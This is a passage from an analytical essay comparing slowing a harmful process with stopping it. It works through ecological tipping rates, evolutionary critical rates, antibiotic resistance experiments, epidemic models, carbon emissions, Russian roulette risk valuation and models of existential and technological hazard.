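Their formula can be read less bleakly. It gives the probability of collapse as B·e^(−CΔ/r), where Δ is the total change in the death rate, r is its speed, and B and C are constants for each community. Δ/r is the time T that the change takes, so the probability is B·e^(−CT). For a community in Argentina with 21 plant and 45 pollinator species, B is 0.88 and C is 0.12, so the probability halves with about every six units of time added. Spreading the change over two units instead of one only lowers the probability from 78 to 69 percent, but it falls to 8 percent over 20 units and below 1 percent over 40.

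Claim B, that a cut in speed is worth more at a high speed than at a low one, therefore fails for these communities over most of the range. Halving the speed of a very fast change hardly helps, just as it hardly helps a pedestrian to be hit by a car at 140 kilometres an hour instead of 160, but halving a slower speed helps a great deal. Whether the safe speeds are "practically zero" depends on how many years one unit of time represents. The result may also be too pessimistic for healthier ecosystems, because Panahi and colleagues sampled starting states evenly from all possible states, so severely disturbed states counted as much as mildly disturbed ones.

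### Populations that must keep adapting

Biologists had studied critical rates before the term rate-induced tipping existed. In models by Lynch and Lande, and by Bürger and Lynch, a population has an inherited trait, such as body size or breeding date, and the environment favours a particular value of it, the optimum. As the climate changes, the optimum moves at a constant speed. *Rapid evolution of quantitative traits* (Kopp and Matuszewski, 2013), a review of this work, explains that the population at first barely responds and falls behind. The further behind it falls, the more strongly natural selection favours the individuals nearest the optimum, and the faster the population evolves. Eventually it evolves as fast as the optimum moves and follows it at a constant distance.

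That distance reduces the number of offspring, and the loss grows roughly with the square of the speed of change, as kinetic energy does. The population dies out if the loss exceeds its capacity to grow. Suppose a perfectly adapted population would grow by 10 percent a generation. At the critical rate of change, falling behind cancels all of that growth. At half the critical rate, the population loses only about 2.5 percentage points and still grows by 7.5 percent. Slowing the change helps in both of the ways described so far, because the loss is convex in speed and there is a speed above which the population cannot survive.

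By the same square law, the critical rate of environmental change rises with the square root of the population's maximum growth rate. Doubling that growth rate through more births therefore raises the critical rate by only about 41 percent. The critical rate is directly proportional to the genetic variation in the trait, so doubling the variation doubles it. Chevin, Lande and Mace (2010), in *Adaptation, Plasticity, and Extinction in a Changing Environment*, point out that a species with long generations must evolve more in each one to keep up with the same yearly change. Its critical rate is therefore usually lower. The critical rate is usually higher when individuals can adjust to new conditions within their own lifetimes.

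Estimates of the maximum sustainable rate of change have fallen. Early models put the limit at about a tenth of a trait's standard deviation (its typical spread among individuals) per generation, which Kopp and Matuszewski consider a reasonable rule of thumb for the upper end. In *Quantitative-genetic analysis of directional adaptation suggests low maximum sustainable rates of change* (2025), Pagel, Gardner and Meade simulated about 120,000 populations with characteristics drawn from field data and put the limit at 2 to 4 percent of a standard deviation or less. Only 5 percent of their populations kept up for all 240,000 simulated generations, and the median population survived for 141.

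For most of the others, a slower pace would only have delayed extinction. Pagel and colleagues found that survival time falls steeply as the population falls further behind the optimum in each generation. By their simplest fitted curve, halving that shortfall lengthens survival by about 60 percent. They also note that a population may change steadily and seem to be adapting well while it falls further behind, until it suddenly collapses. Whether a system is responding is therefore a poor test of whether the pace is safe.

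Some wild populations appear to be near their limits. Great tits in the Netherlands must time their eggs to the spring peak in caterpillars, which warming makes earlier. A study that Kopp and Matuszewski describe found that even mild climate change would move the best laying date at close to the fastest pace the birds could sustain. *Adaptive responses of animals to climate change are most likely insufficient* reaches the conclusion in its title by applying the Bürger and Lynch model more widely, comparing how far animals trail behind the best timing with how far they could trail and still replace their numbers.

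### Tests on bacteria

Researchers can test the effect of pace by raising the dose of an antibiotic at different speeds and seeing which bacteria evolve resistance in time. In *Adaptive Laboratory Evolution of Antibiotic Resistance Using Different Selection Regimes*, Jahn, Munck and colleagues (2017) grew lineages of the gut bacterium *E. coli* in three antibiotics. They raised the dose by 100 percent a day for 24 lineages, 50 percent for another 24 and 25 percent for a third 24. All 48 lineages on the two slower schedules survived to the clinical breakpoint, the dose that doctors use to classify a germ as resistant, but only 4 of the 24 on the fastest schedule did.

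Survival at the same dose therefore depended on the pace of increase. But the lineages on the 50 percent schedule all died before the 14 days were over, because their dose kept rising. Slowing from 100 to 50 percent let them survive past the clinical breakpoint but only postponed their extinction. The experiment ended before the lineages on the 25 percent schedule had faced such high doses, so it doesn't show whether they could have survived them.

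Jahn and colleagues also estimated the speed limit by moving a separate group of lineages each day to the highest dose in which the bacteria still grew well, which should make them evolve resistance about as fast as they can. Whenever the dose on a fixed schedule exceeded what all of these lineages could tolerate, every lineage on that schedule died. This is close to what the models predict for a critical rate, although the measurements for one of the three drugs fluctuated widely.

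A slower change gives a population more time to adapt, and it can also allow adaptations that a fast change would prevent. The University of Washington's *mutant champions save imperiled species from almost certain extinction* (2013) describes an experiment by Haley Lindsey, Benjamin Kerr and colleagues on hundreds of *E. coli* populations. Some of the bacteria that survived slow and moderate increases in an antibiotic had acquired several mutations. When the researchers tested these mutations one at a time, some gave protection only at low doses. Those mutations could not have saved the bacteria from the highest dose, but they prepared the way for others that could. A population exposed to the highest dose at once had no chance to acquire the low-dose mutations first.

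Other experiments also suggest that the pace of change matters. In *Antibiotic Cycling Affects Resistance Evolution Independently of Collateral Sensitivity*, 8 of 25 bacterial populations died out under the steepest increase in an antibiotic, and none of 19 died out under gentler increases. However, the steepest schedule also began at a dose that stops normal bacteria from growing, while the gentler ones began below it, so the higher starting dose may explain the deaths better than the pace does. Outside medicine, *The limit of resistance to salinity in the freshwater cyanobacterium Microcystis aeruginosa* reports that how much salt a freshwater microbe can come to tolerate depends on how fast the salt increases.

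Gradual change helps whatever has to adapt, whether or not people want it to survive. For example, patients suffer when bacteria survive treatment, and Kerr warned that traces of antibiotics in farm and industrial waste might slowly prepare bacteria to resist high doses.

### An epidemic does both kinds of harm

An epidemic can cause harm through its pace, by making so many people ill at once that hospitals are overwhelmed. It also causes harm in proportion to the total number of people who fall ill. Slowing the epidemic affects these two harms differently.

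The reproduction number, R, is the average number of people one infected person infects when nobody is immune. Suppose social distancing lowers R from 2.5 to 1.5 for the whole epidemic. Each case still leads to more than one other, so the epidemic keeps growing. If people are infectious for five days on average, cases at first double about every seven days instead of every two or three.

The standard model of an epidemic assumes that everyone mixes evenly and that people who recover stay immune. In that model, the largest share of the population infected at one time is 1 − (1 + ln R)/R. The share z that catches the disease by the end of the epidemic satisfies z = 1 − e^(−Rz).

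| Reproduction number | Infected at the peak | Infected by the end |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 36% | 97% |
| 2.5 | 23% | 89% |
| 1.5 | 6% | 58% |
| 1 or less | almost none | almost none |

Lowering the epidemic's reproduction number from 2.5 to 1.5 cuts the peak number of people infected by almost three quarters, although the disease still spreads. If hospitals can cope with 10 percent of people being infected at once, they would be overwhelmed at 2.5 but not at 1.5, so slowing the epidemic prevents the overload just as effectively as stopping it would.

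Going from 2.5 to 1.5 reduces the total by only about a third, sparing 31 percent of the population. Going from 1.5 to below 1 spares the remaining 58 percent, so the last cut matters most for the total. The first cut matters more for the peak, lowering it by 17 percentage points, compared with 6 for the last. Claim B therefore holds for the peak over this range but fails for the total in the same epidemic.

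Slowing an epidemic reduces total infections because a fast epidemic overshoots. New infections outnumber recoveries until a share 1 − 1/R of the population has caught the disease, which is 60 percent when R is 2.5. The epidemic then shrinks, but the many people infected at the peak go on to infect others, and the total climbs to 89 percent. When R is 1.5, the epidemic starts to shrink once 33 percent have caught the disease, and far fewer people are infected at that point.

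Some of this benefit remains after people return to normal life. If they stop keeping their distance once the slower epidemic is over, R goes back to 2.5, but only 42 percent of people can still catch the disease, so each new case leads to barely more than one other. A small second wave brings the total infected to about 62 percent, far below 89 percent.

A temporary halt can do worse than slowing the spread. If people hold R below 1 for some months and then return to normal while the disease is still around and nearly everyone is still susceptible, the original epidemic happens later and infects 89 percent of the population. Halting the spread is much better than slowing it if the halt lasts until a vaccine arrives or eliminates the disease. Otherwise claim C, that slowing is worth more than stopping, can hold, because slowing lets immunity build up without the overshoot.

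### Harm that follows the total

Global warming depends mainly on how much carbon dioxide people have emitted in total, and hardly at all on how fast they emitted it. Each 1,000 billion tonnes raises the global temperature by an estimated 0.45°C, with a likely range of 0.27 to 0.63°C, according to *Summary for Policymakers* (Allan, Arias and colleagues), part of the latest full assessment by the United Nations' climate panel, the IPCC. People emitted about 2,390 billion tonnes between 1850 and 2019, which would cause 1.08°C of warming by this estimate. That is close to the panel's best estimate of 1.07°C for all human-caused warming by the 2010s, partly by luck, because the warming from other gases roughly cancels the cooling from particles in the air.

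Suppose the world emits 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. After 25 years, it will have emitted 1,000 billion tonnes and warmed by about 0.45°C. If it halves its emissions but continues until it reaches the same total, it will warm by the same amount over 50 years. If it halves them and still stops after 25 years, it will warm by half as much. A lower rate reduces the final warming only if emissions end for some reason other than reaching a fixed total, such as a cleaner technology arriving on a certain date.

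Carbon dioxide stops raising the temperature only at net zero, when people remove as much of it as they emit. A brief drop in emissions before then has very little effect. Measures against COVID-19 temporarily lowered emissions in 2020, but Allan and colleagues report no detectable decrease in how fast carbon dioxide built up in the air that year. Any effect on the climate was too small to distinguish from natural variation.

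Convexity has a different effect when harm depends on the amount of change. Many kinds of damage probably rise more than proportionally with warming, and the IPCC expects abrupt changes such as forest dieback to become more likely at higher temperatures. If so, each tenth of a degree does more harm than the one before. The last emissions are then the most damaging, so ending them matters more than slowing the early ones.

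Slowing a harmful process has a lasting benefit when the harm fades by itself, but usually only delays harm that accumulates. Methane, a greenhouse gas, lasts only about a decade in the air, so the amount in the air eventually levels off if the flow is steady. Halving the flow from human activity eventually halves the amount that this activity keeps in the air, and the reduction lasts as long as the lower flow does.

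Some harm may keep growing even after a process stops completely, because the level of one thing can set the rate of another. A warmer climate melts ice and expands the oceans year after year, so the sea keeps rising after the warming stops. According to the IPCC, sea level would take centuries to millennia to start falling even if people removed far more carbon dioxide than they emitted. Stopping the warming sooner still leaves less of it to drive the rise.

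### What a delay is still worth

Halving emissions in the example above cuts the pace of warming from 0.18°C a decade to 0.09°C, even when the final temperature is the same. A species that can keep up with at most 0.1°C a decade would die out on the faster path but survive on the slower one, provided it can live at the final temperature. A tree species with very long generations might be unable to keep up with either pace, in which case slower warming would only delay its extinction.

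The IPCC finds that the global temperature has risen faster since 1970 than in any other 50-year period in at least the past 2,000 years. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (2026) reports that researchers believe this pace is too fast for the usual recovery times of ecosystems. If so, warming may exceed the critical rates of many species, and a modest slowdown would save only those near their limit. But critical rates differ so much between species that almost any slowdown should bring warming below the critical rate for some of them.

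Societies also adapt at a limited speed, since they need decades to raise sea walls or move towns. Sea level rose by 3.7 millimetres a year between 2006 and 2018, almost three times the average pace of 1901 to 1971. At the 2006 to 2018 rate, it would rise a little over a foot in a century, which is about what Evan thought people could cope with.

The table compares what slowing and stopping achieve for each source of harm. It assumes that slowing leaves the final amount of change the same and that stopping is permanent.

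| Source of harm | Example | Slowing | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact | A car hits a wall | Reduces the harm, though hardly at all at speeds where it is already total | Prevents all of it if the car stops before the wall |
| Pace | A climate changes faster than a species can adapt | Prevents the failure if the new speed is below the critical rate, and otherwise delays it | Prevents the failure if it comes in time |
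| Amount | Carbon dioxide warms the planet | Delays the harm and gives people time to prepare | Limits the warming to about the level already reached, though some effects continue |

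## Reducing a risk compared with removing it

For disasters that would be total but might not happen, slowing corresponds to reducing the risk and stopping to removing it. Two arguments lead to opposite conclusions about which is worth more. In the first, taking one bullet out of a gun loaded with four is worth more than taking out the only bullet. In the second, which concerns dangers that return every century, the cut that removes the last of the risk is worth the most.

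### A gun with one bullet or four

The economist Richard Zeckhauser devised a problem in which someone is forced to play Russian roulette once with a six-chamber revolver, but can first pay to have one bullet removed. Removing a bullet raises the chance of survival by the same amount, one sixth, whether the gun holds four bullets or one. Yet Kahneman and Tversky reported in *Prospect Theory* (1979) that most people would pay much more to remove the only bullet than to remove one of four.

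Suppose that death has a value of zero to the player, however much money is left over. Let u(w) be the value of being alive with wealth w. With four bullets, the chance of survival is 2/6, and paying x raises it to 3/6. The purchase is worthwhile until

(3/6) u(w − x) = (2/6) u(w), so u(w − x) = ⅔ u(w).

With one bullet, paying y raises the chance of survival from 5/6 to 1, which is worthwhile until u(w − y) = ⅚ u(w). The player should therefore pay for the first removal until life is worth two thirds as much as before, and for the second until it is worth five sixths as much. The table assumes that the value of being alive is proportional to wealth. Other assumptions change the amounts, but x is larger than y as long as more money is better than less.

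| Bullets in the gun | Chance of survival before and after removing one | Share of wealth worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% to 100% | 17% |
| 2 | 67% to 83% | 20% |
| 3 | 50% to 67% | 25% |
| 4 | 33% to 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 17% to 33% | 50% |
| 6 | 0% to 17% | 100% |

In Russian roulette, removing one of four bullets is worth more to a player than removing the only bullet, because the player is less likely to need the money spent on it. After removing one of four, the player still has an even chance of dying and having no use for the money, whereas a player who removes the only bullet is certain to survive and could have used it. Pratt and Zeckhauser (1996) call this the "dead-anyway" effect in *Willingness to Pay and the Distribution of Risk and Wealth*.

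Landsburg's *Another Rationality Test* (2011) makes a similar point almost without algebra. Removing both bullets from a six-chamber gun is worth the same as removing the only bullet from a three-chamber gun, because each reduces a one-third chance of death to zero. Now suppose the captors first toss a coin, execute the player on heads, and use the three-chamber gun on tails. The player should still pay the same amount to remove the bullet, since paying makes no difference if he dies on heads. But with the coin toss, removing the bullet lowers the total chance of death from four sixths to three sixths, the same as removing one of four bullets from the six-chamber gun. Removing one of four is therefore worth as much as removing two of two, which must be worth more than removing one of one.

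### Heirs and taxpayers

One objection is that people care what happens to their money after they die. If money matters as much to the player after death as before, the dead-anyway effect disappears, and removing the only bullet is worth the same as removing one of four. A parent whose family would lose an income might even value money more after death. If it were twice as valuable then, removing the only bullet would be worth about one and a half times as much as removing one of four, at least for small payments.

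Pratt and Zeckhauser think people usually value money more while they are alive than after death. In their example, an extra pound matters a fifth as much to a person after death as before it. By their formula, that person would give up 76 percent of their wealth to remove one of four bullets and 57 percent to remove the only one. Leaving something to heirs therefore narrows the gap between the two amounts but does not necessarily make the second larger.

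Another objection is that certainty has a value of its own, so reducing the probability of death from one sixth to zero is worth more than any other reduction of one sixth. This preference can be consistent, but it departs from the usual calculation, in which equal changes in probability count equally and surviving is worth the same whatever the odds were.

The dead-anyway effect concerns what people would pay with their own money. Pratt and Zeckhauser argue that governments should correct for it, because taxpayers' money does not lose its value when the patient it helps is likely to die. People who knew they would all be equally rich, but not which risks they would face, would want each pound spent where it removed the most risk. By that standard, removing one of four bullets is as good as removing the only bullet, since each saves one life for every six players. But the effect returns when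 the danger is to all of humanity, because if everyone died, nobody would be left to use the money.

### A danger that comes back

Now suppose the captors make the player play every day. With four bullets in the gun, the player will survive half a game on average, and with three, one game, so removing one of the four adds half a game. With a single bullet, the player will survive five games on average, and removing it means the game can no longer kill the player.

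If r is the chance of death in each period, the chance of surviving the first i periods is (1 − r)^i. Adding these chances over all future periods gives the expected number of periods survived:

(1 − r) + (1 − r)² + (1 − r)³ + … = (1 − r)/r.

If humanity faced a 20 percent risk of extinction every century, it could expect to survive 4 more centuries. Permanently cutting the risk to 10 percent would raise the expected number of centuries to 9, a gain of 5. Cutting it from 2 percent to 1 percent would raise the expected number from 49 to 99, a gain ten times as large. Removing the risk would make the number unbounded. This is the opposite of claim B, that a cut is worth more when the starting risk is high than when it is low.

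In this case, unlike Zeckhauser's, the danger returns. The table shows how two equal cuts in the risk per period affect the chance of surviving every period.

| Number of periods | Gain from cutting the risk from 20% to 10% | Gain from cutting it from 10% to zero |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10 points |
| 2 | 17 points | 19 points |
| 10 | 24 points | 65 points |
| 50 | 0.5 points | 99.5 points |

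When people face a danger only once, a cut that reduces the risk and an equal cut that removes the rest save the same number of lives, and the dead-anyway effect can make the first cut worth more to someone who pays for it personally. The more often the danger returns, the more of the benefit comes from the last cut, because people who survive one period face any remaining risk in the next.

### High risk and the value of the future

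In *High risk, low reward*, the philosopher David Thorstad uses the recurring-risk formula to challenge a common argument about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. Many people who work on these risks believe that they are high and that reducing them has astronomical value. Toby Ord, for example, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. Thorstad argues that the belief that the risks are high undermines the belief that reducing them has astronomical value.

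The value of reducing a risk depends on how long the reduction lasts. Suppose people halve the risk for this century only, and each century of human existence is equally valuable. Halving a 20 percent risk makes survival 10 percentage points more likely, and survival brings 5 centuries on average, including the present one. Halving a 2 percent risk makes survival 1 percentage point more likely, but survival then brings 50 centuries on average. The expected gain is half a century in both cases. Removing this century's risk entirely gains one century, whatever the risk was. The unbounded value of removal therefore comes from removing the risk forever, and Thorstad knows of no proposal that could do that.

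Permanent reductions are worth more, but their value is still limited if the risk starts high. Cutting a 20 percent risk by a tenth in every future century adds five ninths of a century, and cutting it by nine tenths adds 45 centuries. Pessimism about the risk has a stronger effect if later centuries are more valuable than this one. If their value grows with the square of time, cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 times as much as the present century when the risk is 20 percent a century, but almost 50,000 times as much when it is 0.2 percent.

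The usual reply is that humanity is in a "time of perils", in which the risk is high now but will soon fall very low. Thorstad agrees that this could make reducing the risk extremely valuable if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is tiny. The next table gives the value, in centuries, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth when the risk is 20 percent a century until the dangerous period ends.

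| Risk per century afterwards | Danger lasts 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a fall in risk. Growing wisdom might help, but nobody has explained how it would cut the risk many times over. Settling other planets would protect people from asteroids, but much less from engineered diseases or hostile AI, which pessimists fear more. Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety until the risk shrinks towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments, but objects that Aschenbrenner treats consumption as the source of danger, when the worst risks come from advancing technology.

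Readers of Harris's *Summary* (2023), a forum post about the paper, complained that it leaves the main reason for expecting safety to a footnote: advanced AI might protect humanity from other dangers if people could control it. One of them, Wei Dai, also found it hard to imagine what could cause a 10 percent risk in every century forever, because a technologically mature civilisation could build defences against every known threat and would no longer face surprises from new inventions. Another reader thought it wishful to expect AI to lower all risks almost to zero, and pointed out that halving a 20 percent risk would only raise humanity's expected survival from 4 centuries to 9.

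*Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* raises a more general objection that does not depend on AI. It argues that Thorstad's conclusion requires near certainty that the risk will never fall to almost zero. Suppose there is a 99 percent chance that the risk stays at 20 percent a century forever, and a 1 percent chance that it drops to one in 100,000 after this century. If humanity survived this century, it could expect about 1,000 more, nearly all of them because of the 1 percent chance. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20 to 18 percent, would be worth about 20 centuries, compared with a tenth of a century if the risk were certain to stay at 20 percent.

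Uncertainty about the size of a constant risk has a similar effect. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate policy assumed an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year. *Extinction risk and longtermism* cites another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, who thought this figure was at least ten times too high. If 0.1 and 0.01 percent are equally credible, the expected survival time is about 5,500 years, compared with about 1,000 years if Stern's figure is correct.

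These replies weaken Thorstad's conclusion but not the underlying comparison, because they also attribute most of the value of surviving this century to futures where the risk stays close to zero for a very long time.

### One risk among several

Ord points out in *The Precipice* (2020) that the value of removing a risk depends on what other risks people face. Suppose that humanity faces two independent dangers this century, one with a 10 percent chance of causing extinction and the other with a 90 percent chance. Its chance of surviving both is 9 percent. Removing the smaller danger raises that to only 10 percent, because the larger one would probably still cause extinction. Removing the larger danger instead raises it to 90 percent, a gain 81 times as large, although the danger itself is only nine times as large.

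The value of removing one danger depends more on the other dangers when they recur. If one danger carries a 10 percent risk every century and all the others together carry another 10 percent, removing the first raises the expected number of centuries from about 4 to 9. If the others carry only 0.1 percent, removing the first raises the number from about 9 to 999. In *Space settlement and the time of perils*, Rendall (2024) accepts one part of Thorstad's challenge, that people would have to reduce all existential risks and not just one or another. Removing a single danger may therefore achieve little of the benefit that the formula gives for removing risk as a whole.

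### What people choose

Kahneman and Tversky found that people give extra weight to outcomes that are certain, which they called the certainty effect. They gave hypothetical choices to students and university staff, mostly in Israel, where a typical family then earned about 3,000 pounds a month. In one problem, 80 percent of 95 people preferred a certain 3,000 pounds to an 80 percent chance of 4,000. The researchers then divided both probabilities by four, which under standard theory should not change anyone's preference. Only 35 percent now preferred a 25 percent chance of 3,000 pounds to a 20 percent chance of 4,000.

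People do not always prefer certainty, though. When the same amounts were losses, 92 percent chose an 80 percent chance of losing 4,000 over a certain loss of 3,000. In the experiment closest to the choice between reducing and removing a risk, Kahneman and Tversky asked 95 Stanford students to imagine a property insurance policy that they found only just worth its price. They then offered a policy at half the price, but if damage occurred, there was a 50 percent chance that the company would return the premium instead of covering the loss. Eighty percent refused it. By the standard theory, anyone to whom each pound matters more as they grow poorer should accept, because the first half of the premium matters less to them than the second and buys an equal reduction in risk.

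In 2020, Ruggeri and colleagues repeated the 1979 choices with about 4,000 people in 19 countries. They found most of the same patterns, though often weaker.

People can show a similar preference when choosing how to save other people's lives. For *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993) sent questionnaires to American legislators, judges, oil and chemical executives, environmentalists, economists and waste experts. About 430 people, or 18 percent, replied. One question described two waste sites, one causing eight cases of cancer a year and the other four. Respondents ranked three ways of cleaning them up. Two would each prevent six cases a year. The third would prevent only five, but would remove all the risk at the site causing four. Even so, 42 percent of respondents ranked the third option above at least one of the others. Psychologists call this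 preference zero-risk bias.

Because the response rate was low, the exact percentage is a poor guide to opinion in these groups, and Baron and colleagues warn that a postal questionnaire cannot show why people answered as they did. Later studies have found very different amounts of zero-risk bias. In a 2017 paper in *Zeitschrift für Psychologie*, Schneider and colleagues therefore asked whether the bias was a real decision strategy or a product of how researchers measure it.

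### When removal deserves a premium

It can be reasonable to prefer removing a risk to reducing it if even a small remaining risk would require expensive precautions. After smallpox stopped spreading naturally in the late 1970s, countries could stop vaccinating the public against it. If they had only reduced it to a few cases a year, they would have had to keep vaccinating and watching for outbreaks, because it could have spread again. The benefit of eliminating the last few cases was therefore much greater than the harm those cases would have done. But some risks still need watching after they have been removed. Laboratories kept samples of the smallpox virus, so governments must guard them and prepare in case the virus escapes.

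Removing a risk can also end losses caused by fear. The US Environmental Protection Agency (2017) reports that homes near the country's worst waste sites lose more than $10,000 in value, and that this effect can extend three miles or more. The agency presumes that complete cleanup would restore the lost value. If partial cleanup would leave buyers just as afraid, homeowners have a good reason to want the whole site cleaned. But this benefit depends on what buyers believe, so accurate information about a small remaining risk might restore some of the value at lower cost.

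Neither consideration appears in the cancer question, where the only stated difference between the options is how many cases they prevent. Choosing the third option to protect health is therefore a mistake, because it removes the risk at one site but leaves seven cases a year across both, while either of the others would leave six. The recurring-risk formula favours removal because extinction in one century also destroys every century after it. Cancers recur too, but one year's cases do not prevent the next year from coming, so the cases add up and each one prevented is worth the same.

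## Whether slower progress lowers the total chance of catastrophe

Slowing technological progress may make each year safer, but the world then takes more years to reach any given level of technology. Halving the speed doubles the time, so if it also halves the danger per year, the total danger stays the same. Whether slowing raises or lowers the total depends on how steeply the danger per year rises with speed.

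### State risk and transition risk

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished state risk, which accrues for as long as the world stays at a given level of technology, from transition risk, which comes from advancing to a new level. Some writers call transition risk step risk or step hazard. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody learns to deflect them, one is more likely to have hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029, so there is some reason to hurry. The total risk of a transition doesn't generally depend on how long it takes, so there is no general reason to rush it or draw it out. The same page gives AI as perhaps the clearest example of a transition risk.

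In a forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one reader compared the problem to crossing a street in the rain. State risk is like falling rain, because running keeps you drier by shortening your time under it. If the drops instead hung motionless in the air, you would hit the same number at any speed, as with transition risk.

The same technology can bring both kinds of risk. The outcome of the first nuclear test was uncertain, and the stockpiles that followed have been a danger every year since.

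### When the danger depends on the level of technology

*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) examines whether faster progress makes a catastrophe more or less likely over the whole future. It plots the hazard rate at every future date, and the area under this curve is the cumulative hazard. If the hazard rate stays at 0.1 percent a year forever, the area grows without limit and a catastrophe is certain eventually. If it starts at 0.1 percent a year and halves every century, the total area is only about 0.14, which gives a 13 percent chance of catastrophe. Humanity can therefore survive indefinitely only if the hazard rate keeps falling fast enough for the total area to stay finite.

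They first suppose that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, and that technology passes through the same levels in the same order whatever its speed. The hazard can then be added up level by level instead of year by year. At speed v, the world takes dA/v years to advance by a small amount dA. If h(A) is the hazard rate at level A, the cumulative hazard is

H = ∫ h(A) dt = ∫ (h(A)/v) dA.

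Speed appears only in the denominator, so moving faster through any level reduces the hazard from that level, and moving slower increases it.

For example, suppose that at full speed the hazard rate is 0.1 percent a year for 50 years and 1 percent a year for the next 50, after which the world is safe.

| Speed | Chance of catastrophe within 100 years | Chance of catastrophe ever |
|---|---|---|
| Double | 24% | 24% |
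| Full | 42% | 42% |
| Half | 10% | 67% |
| Permanent halt in the first stage | 10% | 100% |

Slowing to half speed looks like a great success for the first 100 years, because the world has not yet reached the more dangerous stage. The world then spends 100 years in that stage instead of 50. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner say it is an illusion that faster growth must be riskier because the hazard rate rises sooner. They add that concern for the short term can still be a reason to slow down. Someone who cares mainly about the next few generations might even choose the permanent halt, which takes 550 years to accumulate as much hazard as the full-speed path.

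A halt makes catastrophe certain in this model because it fixes the hazard rate at a level above zero forever. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a disaster that returns the world to its condition in 1924. The hazard rate might have been lower then than now, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs and polluting industrialisation of the past century again. If such disasters kept happening, one of the replays would presumably end in catastrophe.

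The case for speed depends on there being a safe level of technology to reach, and so did the high value of reducing recurring risks. If the hazard rate never falls far enough, a catastrophe is certain at any realistic speed, and slowing down at least postpones it.

### When the danger depends on speed

Some dangers come from making discoveries rather than from having made them. To represent these, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the hazard rate proportional to the speed of progress raised to a power ζ (zeta), the speed exponent. Take a stretch of progress of length L over which the speed v is constant. The hazard rate is c·v^ζ, where c is a constant, and the stretch takes L/v years, so its cumulative hazard is

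H = c·v^ζ × L/v = c·L·v^(ζ − 1).

Halving the speed multiplies the hazard rate by 2^(−ζ) and the time by 2. It therefore multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(1 − ζ).

Suppose the chance of catastrophe over the stretch is 50 percent at full speed, a cumulative hazard of 0.693. If ζ is 2, halving the speed halves the hazard to 0.347, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 1 − e^(−0.347), or 29 percent. The table gives the results for other exponents.

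| Speed exponent, ζ | Hazard rate at half speed | Cumulative hazard at half speed | Chance of catastrophe at half speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | unchanged | 2 times as high | 75% |
| ½ | 0.71 times as high | 1.41 times as high | 62% |
| 1 | half as high | unchanged | 50% |
| 2 | a quarter as high | half as high | 29% |
| 3 | an eighth as high | a quarter as high | 16% |

An exponent of 0 means pure state risk, where speed does not affect the hazard rate. At 1, the risk from each discovery does not depend on how many others people make at the same time. Above 1, discoveries are more dangerous together than one after another, perhaps because the same few inspectors have to check them all. Below 1, they are less dangerous together, perhaps because one precaution can cover several of them.

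### Consequences for the collision argument

Claim A is that slowing helps even without stopping. In a collision, it holds if harm rises with any positive power of speed. Over a fixed amount of progress, it holds only if the hazard rate rises with a power of speed greater than 1, because going slower also lengthens the exposure. For example, if the hazard rate rises with the square of speed, as kinetic energy does, halving the speed cuts the hazard in each year by three quarters but doubles the number of years, so the total hazard falls by half.

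The same reasoning applies when the hazard rate doesn't follow a power law. The hazard of each unit of progress is the hazard rate divided by the speed, so slowing reduces it only if the hazard rate falls proportionally more than the speed. Slowing without stopping can therefore lower the total chance of catastrophe only if the hazard rate is strictly convex in speed, at least over part of the range.

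Claim B, that a cut in speed is worth more at high speed than at low speed, holds in even fewer cases. The cumulative hazard is proportional to v^(ζ − 1), so when ζ is 2 it is proportional to speed, and equal cuts in speed remove equal amounts of hazard. The first cuts remove the most hazard only if ζ is above 2. Even then, they may not lower the chance of catastrophe the most, because that chance levels off near 100 percent when the cumulative hazard is high.

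Suppose that ζ is 2 and the chance of catastrophe is 75 percent at full speed. Halving the speed lowers the chance to 50 percent, a reduction of 25 percentage points. Slowing further, from half speed towards zero, can remove the remaining 50 percentage points. The second half of the slowdown can therefore lower the chance of catastrophe by twice as much as the first, even though the hazard rate, like the energy of the braking car, rises with the square of the speed.

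### Why a halt differs from a slowdown

Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that when all the danger comes from advancing technology, a complete halt is the safest path, even if faster progress is safer than slower progress. After a halt, the world never reaches the later levels of technology, so it never faces the risk of getting to them. A slowdown still takes the world through those levels and only changes how much risk each one brings.

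If ζ is 1 and the danger is spread evenly along the stretch with a 50 percent chance of catastrophe, stopping halfway lowers the chance to 29 percent. Slowing to a hundredth of the former speed at the halfway point leaves the chance at 50 percent if the world eventually completes the stretch. Pausing for 20 years and then carrying on as before also leaves it at 50 percent, unless people use the time to make the rest of the stretch safer.

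Slower progress lowers the risk over a fixed number of years because the world makes less progress in that time, just as lower emissions reduce the warming by a given date. Slowing can also permanently avoid the later risks if something stops progress before it reaches them.

The economist Jones used a model of this kind in *Life and Growth* (2016). In the model, nearly all new ideas are beneficial, but each has a tiny chance of causing massive loss of life, so Jones compares technological progress to Russian roulette. Under many of the usual assumptions about people's preferences, safety eventually matters more than growth. The best growth rate can then be much lower than the maximum, and in some cases zero. Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that Jones's model implicitly sets ζ at 1. Each new idea is then equally dangerous whether the next one follows in a minute or a year, so the total risk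 depends only on the number of ideas.

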